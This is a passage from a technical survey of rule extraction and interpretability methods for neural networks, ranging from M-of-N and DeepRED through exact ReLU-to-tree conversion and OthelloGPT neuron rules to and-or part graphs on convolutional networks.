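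Suh and Jha don't report fidelity either. On the Letter data, their teacher scored 97.0% and the best circuit 75.5%, so the two could have agreed on at most about 78% of cases, averaged over the classes.

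## Rules taken from the network's own units and layers

A tree grown from a network's outputs can't show how the network arrives at them. Suppose two networks both follow the loan rule. One has a hidden unit that switches on when income and record are both in order, and another that switches on for collateral. In the other network, every unit responds only to the sum A + B + 2C, which counts collateral twice. Both networks give the same answer for all eight kinds of applicant, so a method that only queries them will grow the same tree for both. An engineer who wants to know whether a network has a unit for "income and record in order" has to examine its hidden units.

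There is also a practical argument for taking rules from the hidden layers. These layers have already combined the inputs into quantities that help with the task, which leaves less for the rule-extraction algorithm to find.

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) drew the distinction that researchers still use. *Pedagogical* methods treat the network as a black box and learn from its outputs, as Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN does. *Decompositional* methods derive rules from the network's units or layers and then combine them, and *eclectic* methods mix the two. These labels describe where a method gets its information, and the finished rules may not mention any hidden units.

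### Reading a rule off one unit's weights

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, translated rules about DNA from the biological literature into a network with a unit for each conclusion, then trained the network on examples to correct the rules. Each unit therefore had a label from the start, which made the network unusually easy to read. They assumed that training would not change what a unit stood for, and that every unit would be almost fully on or almost fully off.

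Under the second assumption, a unit adds up the weights of its active inputs and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. One can turn the unit into rules by listing every set of inputs sufficient to switch it on, but the number of possible sets doubles with each additional input. Towell and Shavlik limited the search and still got 322 rules for recognising promoters.

The M-of-N method relies on many of a unit's inputs having similar weights. It groups inputs with similar weights and gives each input its group's average weight. It then drops the groups that never affect whether the unit switches on, retrains the thresholds while keeping the weights fixed, and writes what remains as a rule.

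In their example, a unit has seven inputs. After averaging, four have a weight of 1.1 and three have a weight of 6.1. Suppose the threshold is 11:

| Strong inputs on | Total with no weak inputs on | Total with all four weak inputs on | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.4 | off |
| 1 | 6.1 | 10.5 | off |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 | on |
| 3 | 18.3 | 22.7 | on |

The weak inputs never change the outcome, so the method drops them, leaving the rule that the unit is on if at least two of the three strong inputs are on. With a threshold of 10, the weak inputs would matter, because one strong input and all four weak ones would be enough to turn the unit on.

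The method also works when several groups matter. For a unit with the same weights as the soft node that copied the loan network (1 for A and B, 2 for C, and a threshold of 1.5), the method gives the correct rule, "C, or 2 of {A, B}", without any queries.

On the training examples, the extracted rules gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, the points where cells cut superfluous stretches out of a DNA sequence. But when the network was wrong, the rules matched its answer only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions, so they would have been little help in understanding its mistakes.

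### Working down through the layers

Most later networks have several hidden layers, no labels on their units, and activations that take any value within a range. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended an older method for networks with one hidden layer to networks of any depth. It first grows a tree that predicts the network's answer from the activations of the last hidden layer. A path in this tree might give the rule "if unit 2 is above 0.5 and unit 1 is at most 0.6, then class 1".

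For each of these conditions on a unit, DeepRED checks which training examples meet it, then grows another tree that uses the layer below to predict whether an example meets it. It repeats this until the conditions refer to the network's inputs. It then substitutes the rules into each other, so that the final rules predict the network's output directly from its inputs, and deletes any that contradict themselves.

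This substitution multiplies the rules. If "unit 2 is above 0.5" can come about in three ways and "unit 1 is at most 0.6" in four, the single rule above becomes twelve, one for each combination. The growth gets much worse with depth. Suppose every rule has two conditions and each condition can come about in three ways. One rule becomes 9 rules with four conditions each after one substitution, 729 rules with eight conditions each after two, and almost 4.8 million rules after three. Many of these will be contradictory or redundant, but an algorithm has to generate them before it can delete them.

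Zilke and colleagues gave each run up to 24 hours and 10 gigabytes of memory, and about 46% of the runs exceeded one of these limits. On images of handwritten digits, only 4 of 21 runs finished.

Zilke and colleagues got their best result on parity, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of eight yes-or-no inputs are true. Any seven of the inputs don't reveal the answer, so a tree algorithm has no useful first test. A tree trained only on the network's answers never did better than guessing. DeepRED matched the network perfectly when given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, because the network, which they had built by hand, breaks the problem into pairs of inputs, and each pair has only four combinations to learn. With four inputs instead of eight, they note, four well-chosen examples can be enough.

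The finished rule set has 128 rules with eight conditions each. No shorter set of such rules can express parity, but substituting down to the inputs has removed the pairs, the structure inside the network that made the extraction possible.

### Replacing whole rules at once

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids the multiplication with a method called ECLAIRE. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE grows a tree that predicts the network's answer from that layer's units, then turns the tree's paths into rules. For each rule, it grows one tree that predicts from the network's inputs whether all the rule's conditions hold together, such as "unit 2 is above 0.5 and unit 1 is at most 0.6". If that tree has five paths on which they do, ECLAIRE adds five rules to its collection. The numbers of rules produced this way add up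 across rules and layers instead of multiplying. To classify a new input, ECLAIRE takes a majority vote among the rules that apply.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with an improved version of DeepRED and with a tree algorithm that used only the network's outputs. Each cell gives the fidelity and the number of rules, averaged over five runs. The first task is a version of parity with two relevant inputs and eight irrelevant ones.

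| Task | Answers only | DeepRED | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of two inputs | 53.0% / 1 | 88.1% / 9,150 | 91.4% / 87 |
| Breast cancer, by marker | 93.0% / 22 | 92.3% / 4,141 | 94.7% / 48 |
| Breast cancer, by tissue type | 89.3% / 13 | 89.3% / 599 | 89.4% / 30 |
| Particle physics, MAGIC data | 85.4% / 58 | 81.0% / 5,143 | 87.4% / 396 |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE data | 94.1% / 151 | 86.4% / 263 | 94.6% / 1,485 |
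| Letter recognition | 60.3% / 468 | 4.1% / 16,203 | 55.7% / 1,219 |

ECLAIRE is clearly better than DeepRED, which could finish the larger tasks only with trees so small that its rules for letters were no better than guessing. ECLAIRE compares less well with the algorithm in the first column. Apart from parity, which suits methods that look inside the network, ECLAIRE gained at most two percentage points of fidelity, and it used two to ten times as many rules. It did worse on letters, although a variant that also grew a tree directly from the inputs reached 64.7%. The algorithm in the first column learned only from the original examples, and a method like TREPAN, which generates extra inputs, might have done better.

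ECLAIRE uses the hidden layers to find better rules, but its final rules mention only the inputs, so a reader learns no more about what the units do than from a TREPAN tree.

### Keeping the rules for each layer

One way to preserve that information is not to substitute at all. Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, extract rules layer by layer as DeepRED does, but leave them as a chain in a logic program, a list of rules that a computer can reason with directly. Their example is a small trained network that receives two yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is true. It has four units in its first hidden layer and two in its second. The program has six rules, which say in effect:

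- the output is 0 if unit 0 in the second layer is at most −0.372, and otherwise 1;
- that unit is at most −0.372 if unit 1 in the first layer is either at most 0.223 or above 0.746;
- unit 1 is at most 0.223 if both inputs are false, and above 0.746 if both are true.

This shows that an intermediate value of unit 1 means "the inputs differ", which the final input-output rule would not reveal. A method that treated units as either on or off would have missed it.

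However, the network computes unit 0 in the second layer from all four units in the first. The program uses only unit 1 because that unit's value is enough to tell the relevant cases apart. Its rules therefore show which units predict the next layer, but units they leave out may contribute just as much to the calculation.

Trieu and Son also tested the method on the ten-input task from the ECLAIRE experiments. Their best program was right on 94.0% of test cases and the network on 96.3%. On a harder version with three relevant inputs, the figures were 83.4% and 91.9%. They call the closeness of these accuracies fidelity, but with the accuracies on the harder task, the program and the network could have agreed on anywhere from 75.3% to 91.5% of cases.

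The rules still helped Trieu and Son understand the network. Only a few of the 128 hidden units appeared often in the rules, so they trained a new network with just 10 hidden units, and it was as accurate as the old one. Because the program keeps every layer, it grows in proportion to the network, and Trieu and Son concede that it may be hard to inspect by eye.

### A tree that matches the network exactly

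The methods so far approximate the network, but many networks can be converted exactly into a decision tree. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) derives the conversion for networks whose units are *piecewise linear*, meaning that a unit's output plotted against its weighted sum forms straight segments. The most common example is the ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

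Two such units are enough for the loan network. Let s = A + B + 2C, and let

h₁ = max(0, s − 1), h₂ = max(0, s − 2), score = 3h₁ − 3h₂.

When s is 0 or 1, both units and the score are 0. When s is 2, the units are 1 and 0, and the score is 3. When s is 3, the units are 2 and 1, and the score is again 3. The network therefore gives the correct score to all eight kinds of applicant.

To convert it into a tree, ask of each unit whether its sum is positive. Once we know the answers, we can replace each max by either the sum or 0, and what remains is an ordinary linear formula:

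| Is s above 1? | Is s above 2? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| no | yes | impossible |
| yes | no | 3(s − 1) = 3s − 3 |
| yes | yes | 3(s − 1) − 3(s − 2) = 3 |

This is a tree with two tests and, after we delete the impossible branch, three leaves. A second hidden layer would add more tests to the tree. Once the earlier tests have determined which first-layer units are on, each sum in the second layer is a fixed linear formula in the original inputs, so the tree can test whether it is positive. The formula differs between branches because different units are on.

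Other work reaches the same result for particular kinds of network. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) contains a proof for ReLU networks with one output unit, and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives a construction for controllers that choose the output with the highest score. Aytekin extends the claim to any type of unit, but a unit with a smoothly curved activation function needs infinitely many branches at a single node, so the extension has little practical use.

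Each ReLU unit adds one level to the tree, so a network with d hidden units has up to 2ᵈ leaves. That is 1,024 for 10 units, about a million for 20, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64, which is a small layer by current standards. Some of these leaves are impossible, like the one above, and can be deleted without changing the tree's output. Aytekin suggests also deleting leaves that no training example reaches, but then the tree is no longer guaranteed to match the network on unfamiliar inputs. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses the same relationship in the opposite direction, to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves using only M units.

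An exact tree can be hard to read even when it is small. The loan tree has three leaves, but the rule "collateral, or income and record" appears nowhere in it. Its middle leaf groups applicants who have only collateral with those who have income and record but no collateral. Applicants with collateral and a steady income are in a different leaf, although the network approves them for the same reason as those with collateral alone. The tree's tests are weighted sums of all the inputs and follow the steps of the network's arithmetic. Towell and Shavlik had already described this difficulty in 1993, writing that rule extraction should avoid errors without simply rewriting the network as rules.

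Exact trees are informative for very small networks. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree has 16 leaves, of which 5 remain after he removes impossible branches, and each contains a straight line. The breaks between the lines are at −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1, so the network has not learned that x² is symmetric around zero. Above 1, the network computes 3.47x − 2.83, which gives 14.5 instead of 25 at x = 5. A tree fitted to sampled outputs could not guarantee what the network computes outside the sampled range.

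### Rules for single neurons in a transformer

Large language models are transformers, which have far too many units for an exact tree. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) instead looked for a short rule for each neuron. OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million weights that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from sequences of random legal moves. Nobody gave it the rules, but over 99% of its predicted moves are legal. Earlier researchers had found that its internal states represent each square of the board as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move.

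Singh and colleagues described each position by 320 yes-or-no features: the three possible states of each of the 64 squares, the square of the last move, and the discs it flipped. For every neuron, they grew a tree that predicts the neuron's activation from these features, using 6,000 games and at most four tests per path. They then sorted the leaves into "on" and "off" by activation. The paths to the "on" leaves make up the neuron's rule, an OR of ANDs. Finally, they simplified the conditions, so that "not theirs and not empty" became "mine".

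One such condition might be "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". These squares lie on a diagonal, and a player may move to an empty square if the move traps the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. A neuron that switches on for this pattern has detected that C0 is a legal move.

R² measures how well a tree describes its neuron, as the share of the variation in the neuron's activation that the tree accounts for. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%, had a tree with an R² above 0.7. Weighted sums of a few features did worse, as did an older algorithm that learns rules directly. The neurons that rules describe best are mostly in layers 5 and 6, where the network computes which moves are legal.

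Singh and colleagues also intervened in the network, because a rule can predict a neuron's activation well even if the network doesn't use the neuron in the way the rule suggests. They first replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Its performance dropped sharply when they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activation.

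They then tested individual patterns. For each of the 60 squares where a player can move, they chose two patterns of three squares that each make the move legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They found the neurons whose rules matched one pattern and set them to zero. If the rules are right, this should make the network less likely to predict the move when only that pattern makes it legal, and should have little effect when only the other pattern does. The table gives the results over 500 test games, including a second analysis without the 12 squares nearest the centre.

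| Effect on the legal move | Matching pattern, 60 squares | Other pattern, 60 squares | Matching pattern, 48 squares | Other pattern, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The effect is always larger for the matching pattern, which is good evidence that these neurons help to do what their rules describe. The average fall in probability is about twice as large. Singh and colleagues report a difference of roughly five to ten times, but that holds only for the rarer, near-total falls and after they excluded the central squares, where the results had been weaker. Even with those squares excluded, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds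 of cases, so the network must have other ways of recognising it.

Some of these may involve neurons that the trees describe badly. A tree with four tests per path can't express an AND of five conditions, and no tree for a single neuron can capture a pattern that several neurons represent jointly. A rule also describes only when a neuron switches on, not what effect it then has. Among the four neurons whose trees best matched "the disc on G2 has just flipped", two passed on the information that G2 now belongs to the opponent, and the other two did something else.

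The method also needs a list of features to build rules from. In Othello, 320 features describe everything relevant about a position, but nobody has a comparable list for ordinary text. Singh and colleagues found that trees worked about as well when the board position came from the network's internal states instead of from the game. The method therefore doesn't need an outside record of the features, though researchers still have to know which features to look for.

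## And-or graphs grown on a pretrained image network

*Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2017) links named parts of animals to units inside an image network and organises the links as an and-or graph. The method used a handful of boxes drawn around parts such as a sheep's head. Anyone can draw these boxes, whereas nobody can list the relevant features of photographs as Singh and colleagues did for Othello positions. *Mining Interpretable AOG Representations from Convolutional Networks via Active Question Answering* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2018) develops the method further.

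Their networks are *convolutional*. A layer consists of filters, each a small set of weights that the network applies at every position of the layer's input. A filter's results form a grid called its *feature map*, and each cell of the grid is a unit. An active unit means the filter's pattern occurs at the corresponding place in the image.

One filter often responds to several parts, such as the head and neck of a horse, so no single name fits it. Zhang and colleagues argue that the responses can still be sorted by position. If a filter responds where a head should be, and other filters respond in the right places around it, the response probably belongs to the head. The same filter's response further down may belong to the neck. The graph records which responses go together and where they should be.

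The network's weights stay fixed while the graph grows, so a user can later add a graph for the tail without changing the one for the head. However, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the network for each kind of animal, training it to distinguish images of that animal from other images. The graph therefore describes a specialised version of the original network.

### The four layers

The part and-or graph has alternating layers of alternatives and components, with the network's units at the bottom.

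| Layer | Type | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic part | OR | A sheep's head | Score of the best template |
| Part template | AND | A black head seen from the side | Sum of the latent patterns' scores and their spatial fit |
| Latent pattern | OR | An eye, or the neck next to the head | Score of the best unit |
| Unit | Terminal | One cell of a filter's feature map | Activation, minus penalties for being out of place |

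A *latent pattern* is a square region in the feature map of one filter, a third of the map's width and height. All units in the square are its children. Having several units to choose from allows for differences in where an eye appears from one photograph to the next. Some latent patterns cover the surroundings of a part, because a neck helps to locate a head.

An active unit scores 1.5 times its normalised activation, and an inactive one scores −4.5. The unit then loses points for its distance from the pattern's usual position and for a poor match with nearby patterns in the next layer up. Both kinds of OR node take the score of their best child:

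S(u) = max S(child).

An AND node v adds up its latent patterns u:

S(v) = Σ [S(u) + fit(u, v)], where fit(u, v) = −λ min(‖p(u) + Δ(u) − p(v)‖², d²).

Here p(u) is the position of the selected unit, Δ(u) is the usual displacement from the pattern to the centre of the part, and p(v) is the centre of the part in this image. Each latent pattern thus implies a position for the centre, and the algorithm picks the centre with the highest total. The constant d, 37 pixels, limits how much a single misplaced pattern can lower the total.

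A missing pattern lowers a template's score, but strong patterns elsewhere can make up for it, so an AND node, unlike a logical AND, does not require all its children to be present. An OR node selects one child even when several would fit.

### Parsing one image

Suppose a graph for a sheep's head has two templates, a side view and a front view, each with three latent patterns. To keep the invented numbers small, positions are horizontal only, each unit has a single penalty for being out of place, and the misfit penalty is 0.05 times the squared distance, up to a maximum of 5.

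| Template | Latent pattern | Selected unit | Next-best unit | Implied centre | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side view | Eye | a: 5 − 1 = 4 | b: 6 − 3 = 3 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Side view | Muzzle | c: 3 − 0 = 3 | d: 2 − 1 = 1 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Side view | Neck | e: 4 − 2 = 2 | f: 1 − 0 = 1 | 56 | 0.8 |
| Front view | Left eye | g: 5 − 1 = 4 | h: 4 − 2 = 2 | 50 | 0.45 |
| Front view | Right eye | i: −4.5 − 0 = −4.5 | j: −4.5 − 1 = −5.5 | 53 | 0 |
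| Front view | Nose | k: 3 − 0 = 3 | l: 3 − 1 = 2 | 56 | 0.45 |

The side view uses unit a for the eye, even though unit b is more active, because a is closer to where the eye usually is. The three patterns of the side view imply centres at 50, 50 and 56, and the centre with the lowest total misfit is 52. The side view scores 4 + 3 + 2 − 1.2 = 7.8. The front view's best centre is 53, and it scores 4 − 4.5 + 3 − 0.9 = 1.6. This score is low mainly because no unit responds where the right eye should be.

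The top OR node therefore selects the side view and places the head at 52. The parse graph consists of the head, the side view, its three latent patterns, and units a, c and e. If the neck pattern had implied a centre at 90 instead of 56, the best centre would have been 50, with a misfit of 5. The score would have dropped to 4, but the head would not have moved towards 90.

### Finding the latent patterns

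People supply the top two layers. They draw a box around the part in a few images and state which template each one belongs to. The average size of a template's boxes becomes the fixed size of its predictions. The algorithm then only has to find the latent patterns, which means choosing filters and positions within their feature maps. It goes through the candidates and gives each one the score

Score(u) = mean over annotated images [S(u) + fit(u, v*)] + 5 × mean over all images of the animal [S′(u) − 0.4 ‖Δ(u)‖²],

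where v* is the annotated part and S′(u) counts only the selected unit's activation and its distance from the pattern's usual position.

The first half of the formula favours patterns that are active in the annotated images and lie at a steady distance from the part. The second half, which needs no boxes, favours patterns that occur in many images of the animal and lie close to the part. If the one annotated sheep stands beside a fence post, a pattern that responds to the post may score well on the first half, but it will score badly on the second because most sheep have no post beside them. The second half therefore lets the method work with one to three boxes per template.

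A template's total is a sum over its patterns, so the algorithm can rank candidate patterns individually instead of testing combinations. It keeps the best ones from each layer of the network and drops near-duplicates within the same filter.

In the first version, Zhang and colleagues defined three templates per part by hand. With one box per template, the predicted centre of the head fell inside the true box in 73.0% of the images in one data set. Using four boxes per template raised this only to 75.1%. They concluded that adding templates would help more than adding boxes, so the next version let the set of templates grow.

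### Questions and answers

In *Mining Object Parts from CNNs via Active Question-Answering*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues start with few or no templates and have a program choose which images a person checks. The program uses the current graph to locate the part in every unannotated image, then picks one image and prompts the person to choose one of five answers about whether the template and the location are right.

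| Answer | What happens next |
|---|---|
| 1. The template and the location are both right | Nothing needs correcting |
| 2. The template is right, the location is wrong | The person draws the box, and the program refines the template |
| 3. Both are wrong | The person draws the box, names the right template and states whether the animal is flipped; the program refines that template |
| 4. The part has an appearance with no template yet | The person draws the box, and the program adds a template |
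| 5. The part is not in the image | The program records that it is absent |

To choose the next image, the program converts each graph score into an estimated probability that the image contains the part. It compares these estimates with the share of images that have contained the part so far, and it picks the image whose annotation should bring the two closest together. With the simplifications that Zhang and colleagues made in their experiments, the predicted gain from asking about image I is proportional to

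shortfall(I) × Σ P(I′) exp(−4 dist(I, I′)).

The shortfall is how far the image's score lies below the average for annotated images. The sum runs over all images I′ of the animal except those that the graph currently assigns to a different template. P(I′) is the probability that I′ contains the part, and dist is small when the network's top convolutional layer represents the two images similarly.

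Suppose an image of a sheep lying on its back has a shortfall of 10 and three similar images, each at a distance of 0.1, while an image of a grazing sheep has a shortfall of 4 and 20 similar images at the same distance. If all these images show a head, the gains are 10 × (1 + 3 × 0.67) = 30 and 4 × (1 + 20 × 0.67) = 58. The program selects the grazing sheep for its next question because the answer will improve many more predictions, even though the program already fits that image better.

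### How well the graphs locate parts

Zhang and colleagues took units from the last nine of the 13 convolutional layers in VGG-16, a network pretrained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. They tested the graphs on six kinds of animal from the PASCAL VOC Part data, 30 from the ILSVRC 2013 data, and the CUB200-2011 collection of about 11,800 bird photographs, which they treated as a single category.

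The *normalised distance* is the distance between the predicted and true centres of the part, divided by the diagonal of the animal's bounding box. For an animal with a diagonal of 300 pixels, a value of 0.148 is an error of about 44 pixels. All test images were cropped to the animal, so the graph only had to find the part within it.

The most important of the thirteen baselines is Fast R-CNN, a detector that fine-tunes a whole network on the annotated boxes. One version trains directly on the parts, while the other trains first on boxes around whole animals. The table shows the better version's result for each task, with the number of part annotations in brackets.

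| Data and part | Graph, 10 annotations | Graph, more annotations | Best Fast R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL, heads | 0.148 | – | 0.161 (30) |
| PASCAL, necks | 0.152 | – | 0.244 (30) |
| PASCAL, noses, muzzles and beaks | 0.164 | – | 0.297 (30) |
| CUB200, birds' foreheads | 0.0626 | 0.0434 (20) | 0.1989 (60) |
| ILSVRC, heads of 30 animals | 0.1126 | 0.0965 (20), 0.0909 (30) | 0.1045 (30) |

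On the PASCAL and bird data, the graph does better than Fast R-CNN with a third or less of the annotations. On the ILSVRC average, the graph with ten annotations beats the Fast R-CNN version trained directly on parts, which scored 0.1252, but not the better version with 30 annotations. With 20 annotations, the graph beats both.

Fast R-CNN has to fit a very large number of weights to a few annotated boxes, and it improves quickly with more. On PASCAL heads, its error fell from 0.232 with 10 annotations to 0.161 with 30. The results therefore support using the graph when annotations are scarce, but they don't show which method would have the lower error with thousands.

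The choice of images matters. On the bird data, a graph grown from 20 randomly chosen annotations had an error of 0.1084, two and a half times that of the graph grown by question and answer. But the question-and-answer graph required a person to answer 112 questions, only 20 of which involved drawing a box, so counting only the boxes leaves out much of the person's work.

The graph locates the centre of a part better than its extent, because each template has a fixed size. Zhang and colleagues combined the graph with Fast R-CNN for a stricter test, which counts a prediction as correct if the overlap of the predicted and true boxes is at least half of their combined area. With 30 annotations, Fast R-CNN alone was right on 45.7% of the PASCAL parts. The combination was right on 33.0% with ten annotations and 50.5% with 30.

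### Whether the graph explains the network

Zhang and colleagues present the graph both as a way to find parts and as an explanation of the network, but the evidence that it explains the network is weaker.

People choose the alternatives at the top of the graph, so six templates for a sheep's head do not show that the network distinguishes six kinds of head. The annotators were not trained for the task, and Zhang and colleagues report that the differences between templates were often so vague that an annotator could have assigned a part to either of two. A different annotator might therefore produce a graph with different alternatives for the same network.

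The graph's size also makes it hard to read. With ten annotations, a PASCAL graph has about six templates on average, each with about 3,800 latent patterns, and each pattern has about 94 units to choose from. The nine layers contain 3,840 filters in total, so a template has roughly one latent pattern per filter. Parsing an image selects one template and about 3,800 units. Zhang and colleagues show image patches for some of the patterns, and the patches within a pattern look alike, but there are too many patterns for anyone to check them all. Labels such as "eye" and "neck" in the example above are also a viewer's interpretation, because the annotators name only the part and its templates.

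Most importantly, the experiments measure how well the graph finds a head, whereas the network's task is to decide whether the image shows a sheep. The graph does not use the network's final layers, which make that decision, and it gives no classification of its own, so one cannot measure its fidelity to the network's classifications. A network might recognise sheep mostly by their wool and still have units that respond to heads. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) themselves mention a similar case in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, in which a network may rely on hair to decide whether a person is smiling. Locating the mouth from that network's units would tell us little about its decision. One could test whether the selected units matter by switching them off and seeing whether the classification changes, as Singh and colleagues later did with neurons in OthelloGPT.

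Zhang and colleagues have a good reply to part of this. They describe their goal as clarifying what the convolutional layers represent, which is a different question from how the network classifies. Ten boxes are far too few to teach a detector how varied heads look, and the network's weights do not change while the graph grows, so most of the information about heads must already have been in the network. They could also say that people need human names to talk about the network's contents at all.

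This reply supports the claim that units in the network carry information about where the head is. It does not show that the network uses this information, or that the network itself has the graph's division into templates and patterns. Growing the same graph on a network with random weights would have been a useful control, because some of the accuracy may come from the crop and the spatial model. In a cropped photograph of a standing sheep, the head is usually in one of a few places.

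### A graph learned without part labels

The *explanatory graph* does not need annotators to discover patterns. Zhang and colleagues give every filter a fixed number of nodes, and an algorithm assigns the filter's responses to them. For VGG-16, they use four layers, with 40 nodes per filter in the lower two and 20 in the upper two. Each of these layers has 512 filters, so the graph has 61,440 nodes.

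The algorithm treats a feature map as a cloud of points, with more points where the filter responds more strongly, and explains the cloud as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, one for each node. An extra component absorbs responses that fit no node. A node's cluster can move from image to image. Its expected position depends on up to 15 related nodes in the layer above, each of which predicts

expected position = position found for the related node + usual displacement.

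If an ear usually lies 20 pixels above a face, and the algorithm has found the face at a height of 100, it expects the ear at 120. Learning starts at the top layer, where each node has a fixed expected position, and works down. Within each layer, the algorithm alternates between assigning responses to nodes and updating the nodes' usual positions and their links to the layer above. It treats a response as noise if the response has no stable distance from any pattern in the layer above.

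Zhang and colleagues checked whether a node stands for the same part in different photographs by measuring the distances from the node's position to the bird's head, back and tail. If the node always marks the same part, these distances should vary little between images. *Location instability* is the average standard deviation of these distances, as a share of the image diagonal.

| Network | Single filters | Explanatory graph |
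|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1398 | 0.0638 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1328 | 0.0848 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.1346 | 0.0858 |
| VAE-GAN encoder | 0.1944 | 0.1066 |

The graph's nodes are more stable than single filters in all four networks. Part of the difference may come from the method, since a node's score partly depends on how close it is to the expected position, while a single filter's position is wherever it responds most strongly in the map. Human judges also looked at the image regions where each node scored highest and found that these showed the same part more consistently than the regions for single filters.

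Zhang and colleagues then used the nodes as latent patterns in a part and-or graph with three annotations per part. The average error on the ILSVRC animals was 0.1250, compared with 0.1344 when the annotations had also guided the search for patterns. The corresponding errors were 0.1765 and 0.1767 on PASCAL, and 0.0862 and 0.0915 on the bird data. So the annotations are needed only to name useful patterns, not to find them. This partly answers the worry about annotators, although people still supply the templates. It does not address the network's decisions, and Zhang and colleagues call the explanatory graph "a rough representation of the CNN".

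### Parsing as part of the computation

Wu and colleagues avoid the gap between the graph and the decision by building an and-or graph into their object detector. The detector divides each candidate region into a grid, for example of three by three cells. A rectangle of cells can either stay whole or split into two along a vertical or horizontal line, and the same choice applies to each piece. The graph contains every division these rules allow. It replaces a standard step that pools the scores of the cells, so the class scores have to pass through it.

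An AND node adds the scores of its two pieces. In the first stage of training, called folding, an OR node averages its children's scores so that every division receives some training. In the second stage, called unfolding, it takes the highest score for each class. Suppose a rectangle of two cells scores 5 as a whole and its pieces score 4 and 2, which add up to 6. Folding gives the average of 5 and 6, which is 5.5, and unfolding gives 6. The detector then divides the unfolding score by the number of pieces, 2, and the folding score by the average number of pieces, 1.5. The results are about 3.7 for folding and 3 for unfolding. Because the OR node takes the maximum before this division, positive scores favour splitting a region into more pieces, even when the whole scores higher than the average piece.

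The detector uses the selected division to compute its score, and Wu and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of leading detectors. But the pieces are unnamed rectangles, and the graph does not describe the convolutional layers below it, where most of the computation takes place. A user can see that the detector divided a region into, say, a left half and two quarters, but has to guess what it detected in each.

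### A decision tree over parts

In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) studied how much each part contributes to the network's score for a category, which the part graphs did not show.

They first added a training term, the *filter loss*, which pushes each filter in the top convolutional layer to respond at one place in an image or not at all. The loss is based on the assumption that a shape that appears in many places is probably texture, while a part appears once. This suits heads better than eyes, since a face seen from the front has two eyes. Training needs no part labels, and people name the filters afterwards. The loss reduces the mixing of parts that the earlier graphs had to separate, but it also means that the method explains a network specially trained to be easier to interpret.

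The layers after the top convolutional layer are piecewise linear, so for any one image they reduce to a weighted sum, just as the loan network did once we knew which of its units were on. Zhang and colleagues combine each filter's responses into one number x(d) and write the score as

y ≈ Σ g(d) x(d) + b,

where g(d) is how strongly the score changes with filter d, and b is a constant. The product g(d)x(d) is the filter's contribution. In their illustration, one head filter contributes 2.32% and one filter for feet 0.72%.

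Each training image of the category starts as a leaf with its own list of weights g. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two nodes whose combination most improves its measure of fit, until no merge improves it. Nodes near the root describe what many images have in common, for example that the network relies on the head for standing birds and on the wings for flying ones. Nodes further down describe rarer cases. For a new image, the path through the tree gives increasingly detailed lists of contributions.

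This tree differs from those grown by TREPAN or by Frosst and Hinton because its nodes contain no if-then tests. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018) notes that the tree "is not designed for classification". Zhang and colleagues argue that it reflects the network's predictions more directly and strictly than a distilled tree, because its weights come from the network itself. That is true of the weights for a single image, before the algorithm averages over positions and merges nodes.

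Even exact weights can mislead, as the loan network with two hidden units shows. For an applicant with only collateral, the score follows the formula 3A + 3B + 6C − 3, so collateral contributes 6 and the constant −3. For an applicant with collateral and a steady income, the formula is just the constant 3. All the weights are 0, so neither collateral nor income appears to contribute anything, although the network would refuse the same applicant without the collateral. The weights describe how the score responds to small changes. To find out what would happen without a part, a reader has to remove it and run the network again.

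Zhang's later method for building and-or graphs masks combinations of input variables, records how the network's output changes, and builds the graph from those changes instead of from named parts.

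## And-or logic fitted to the network's output on one input

*Masking* an input variable means replacing it with a fixed baseline value that stands for its absence. An input with ten variables has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 masked versions, counting the intact input and the one with everything masked. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University claims that a few AND and OR relationships between an input's variables usually reproduce a trained network's output on all of that input's masked versions.

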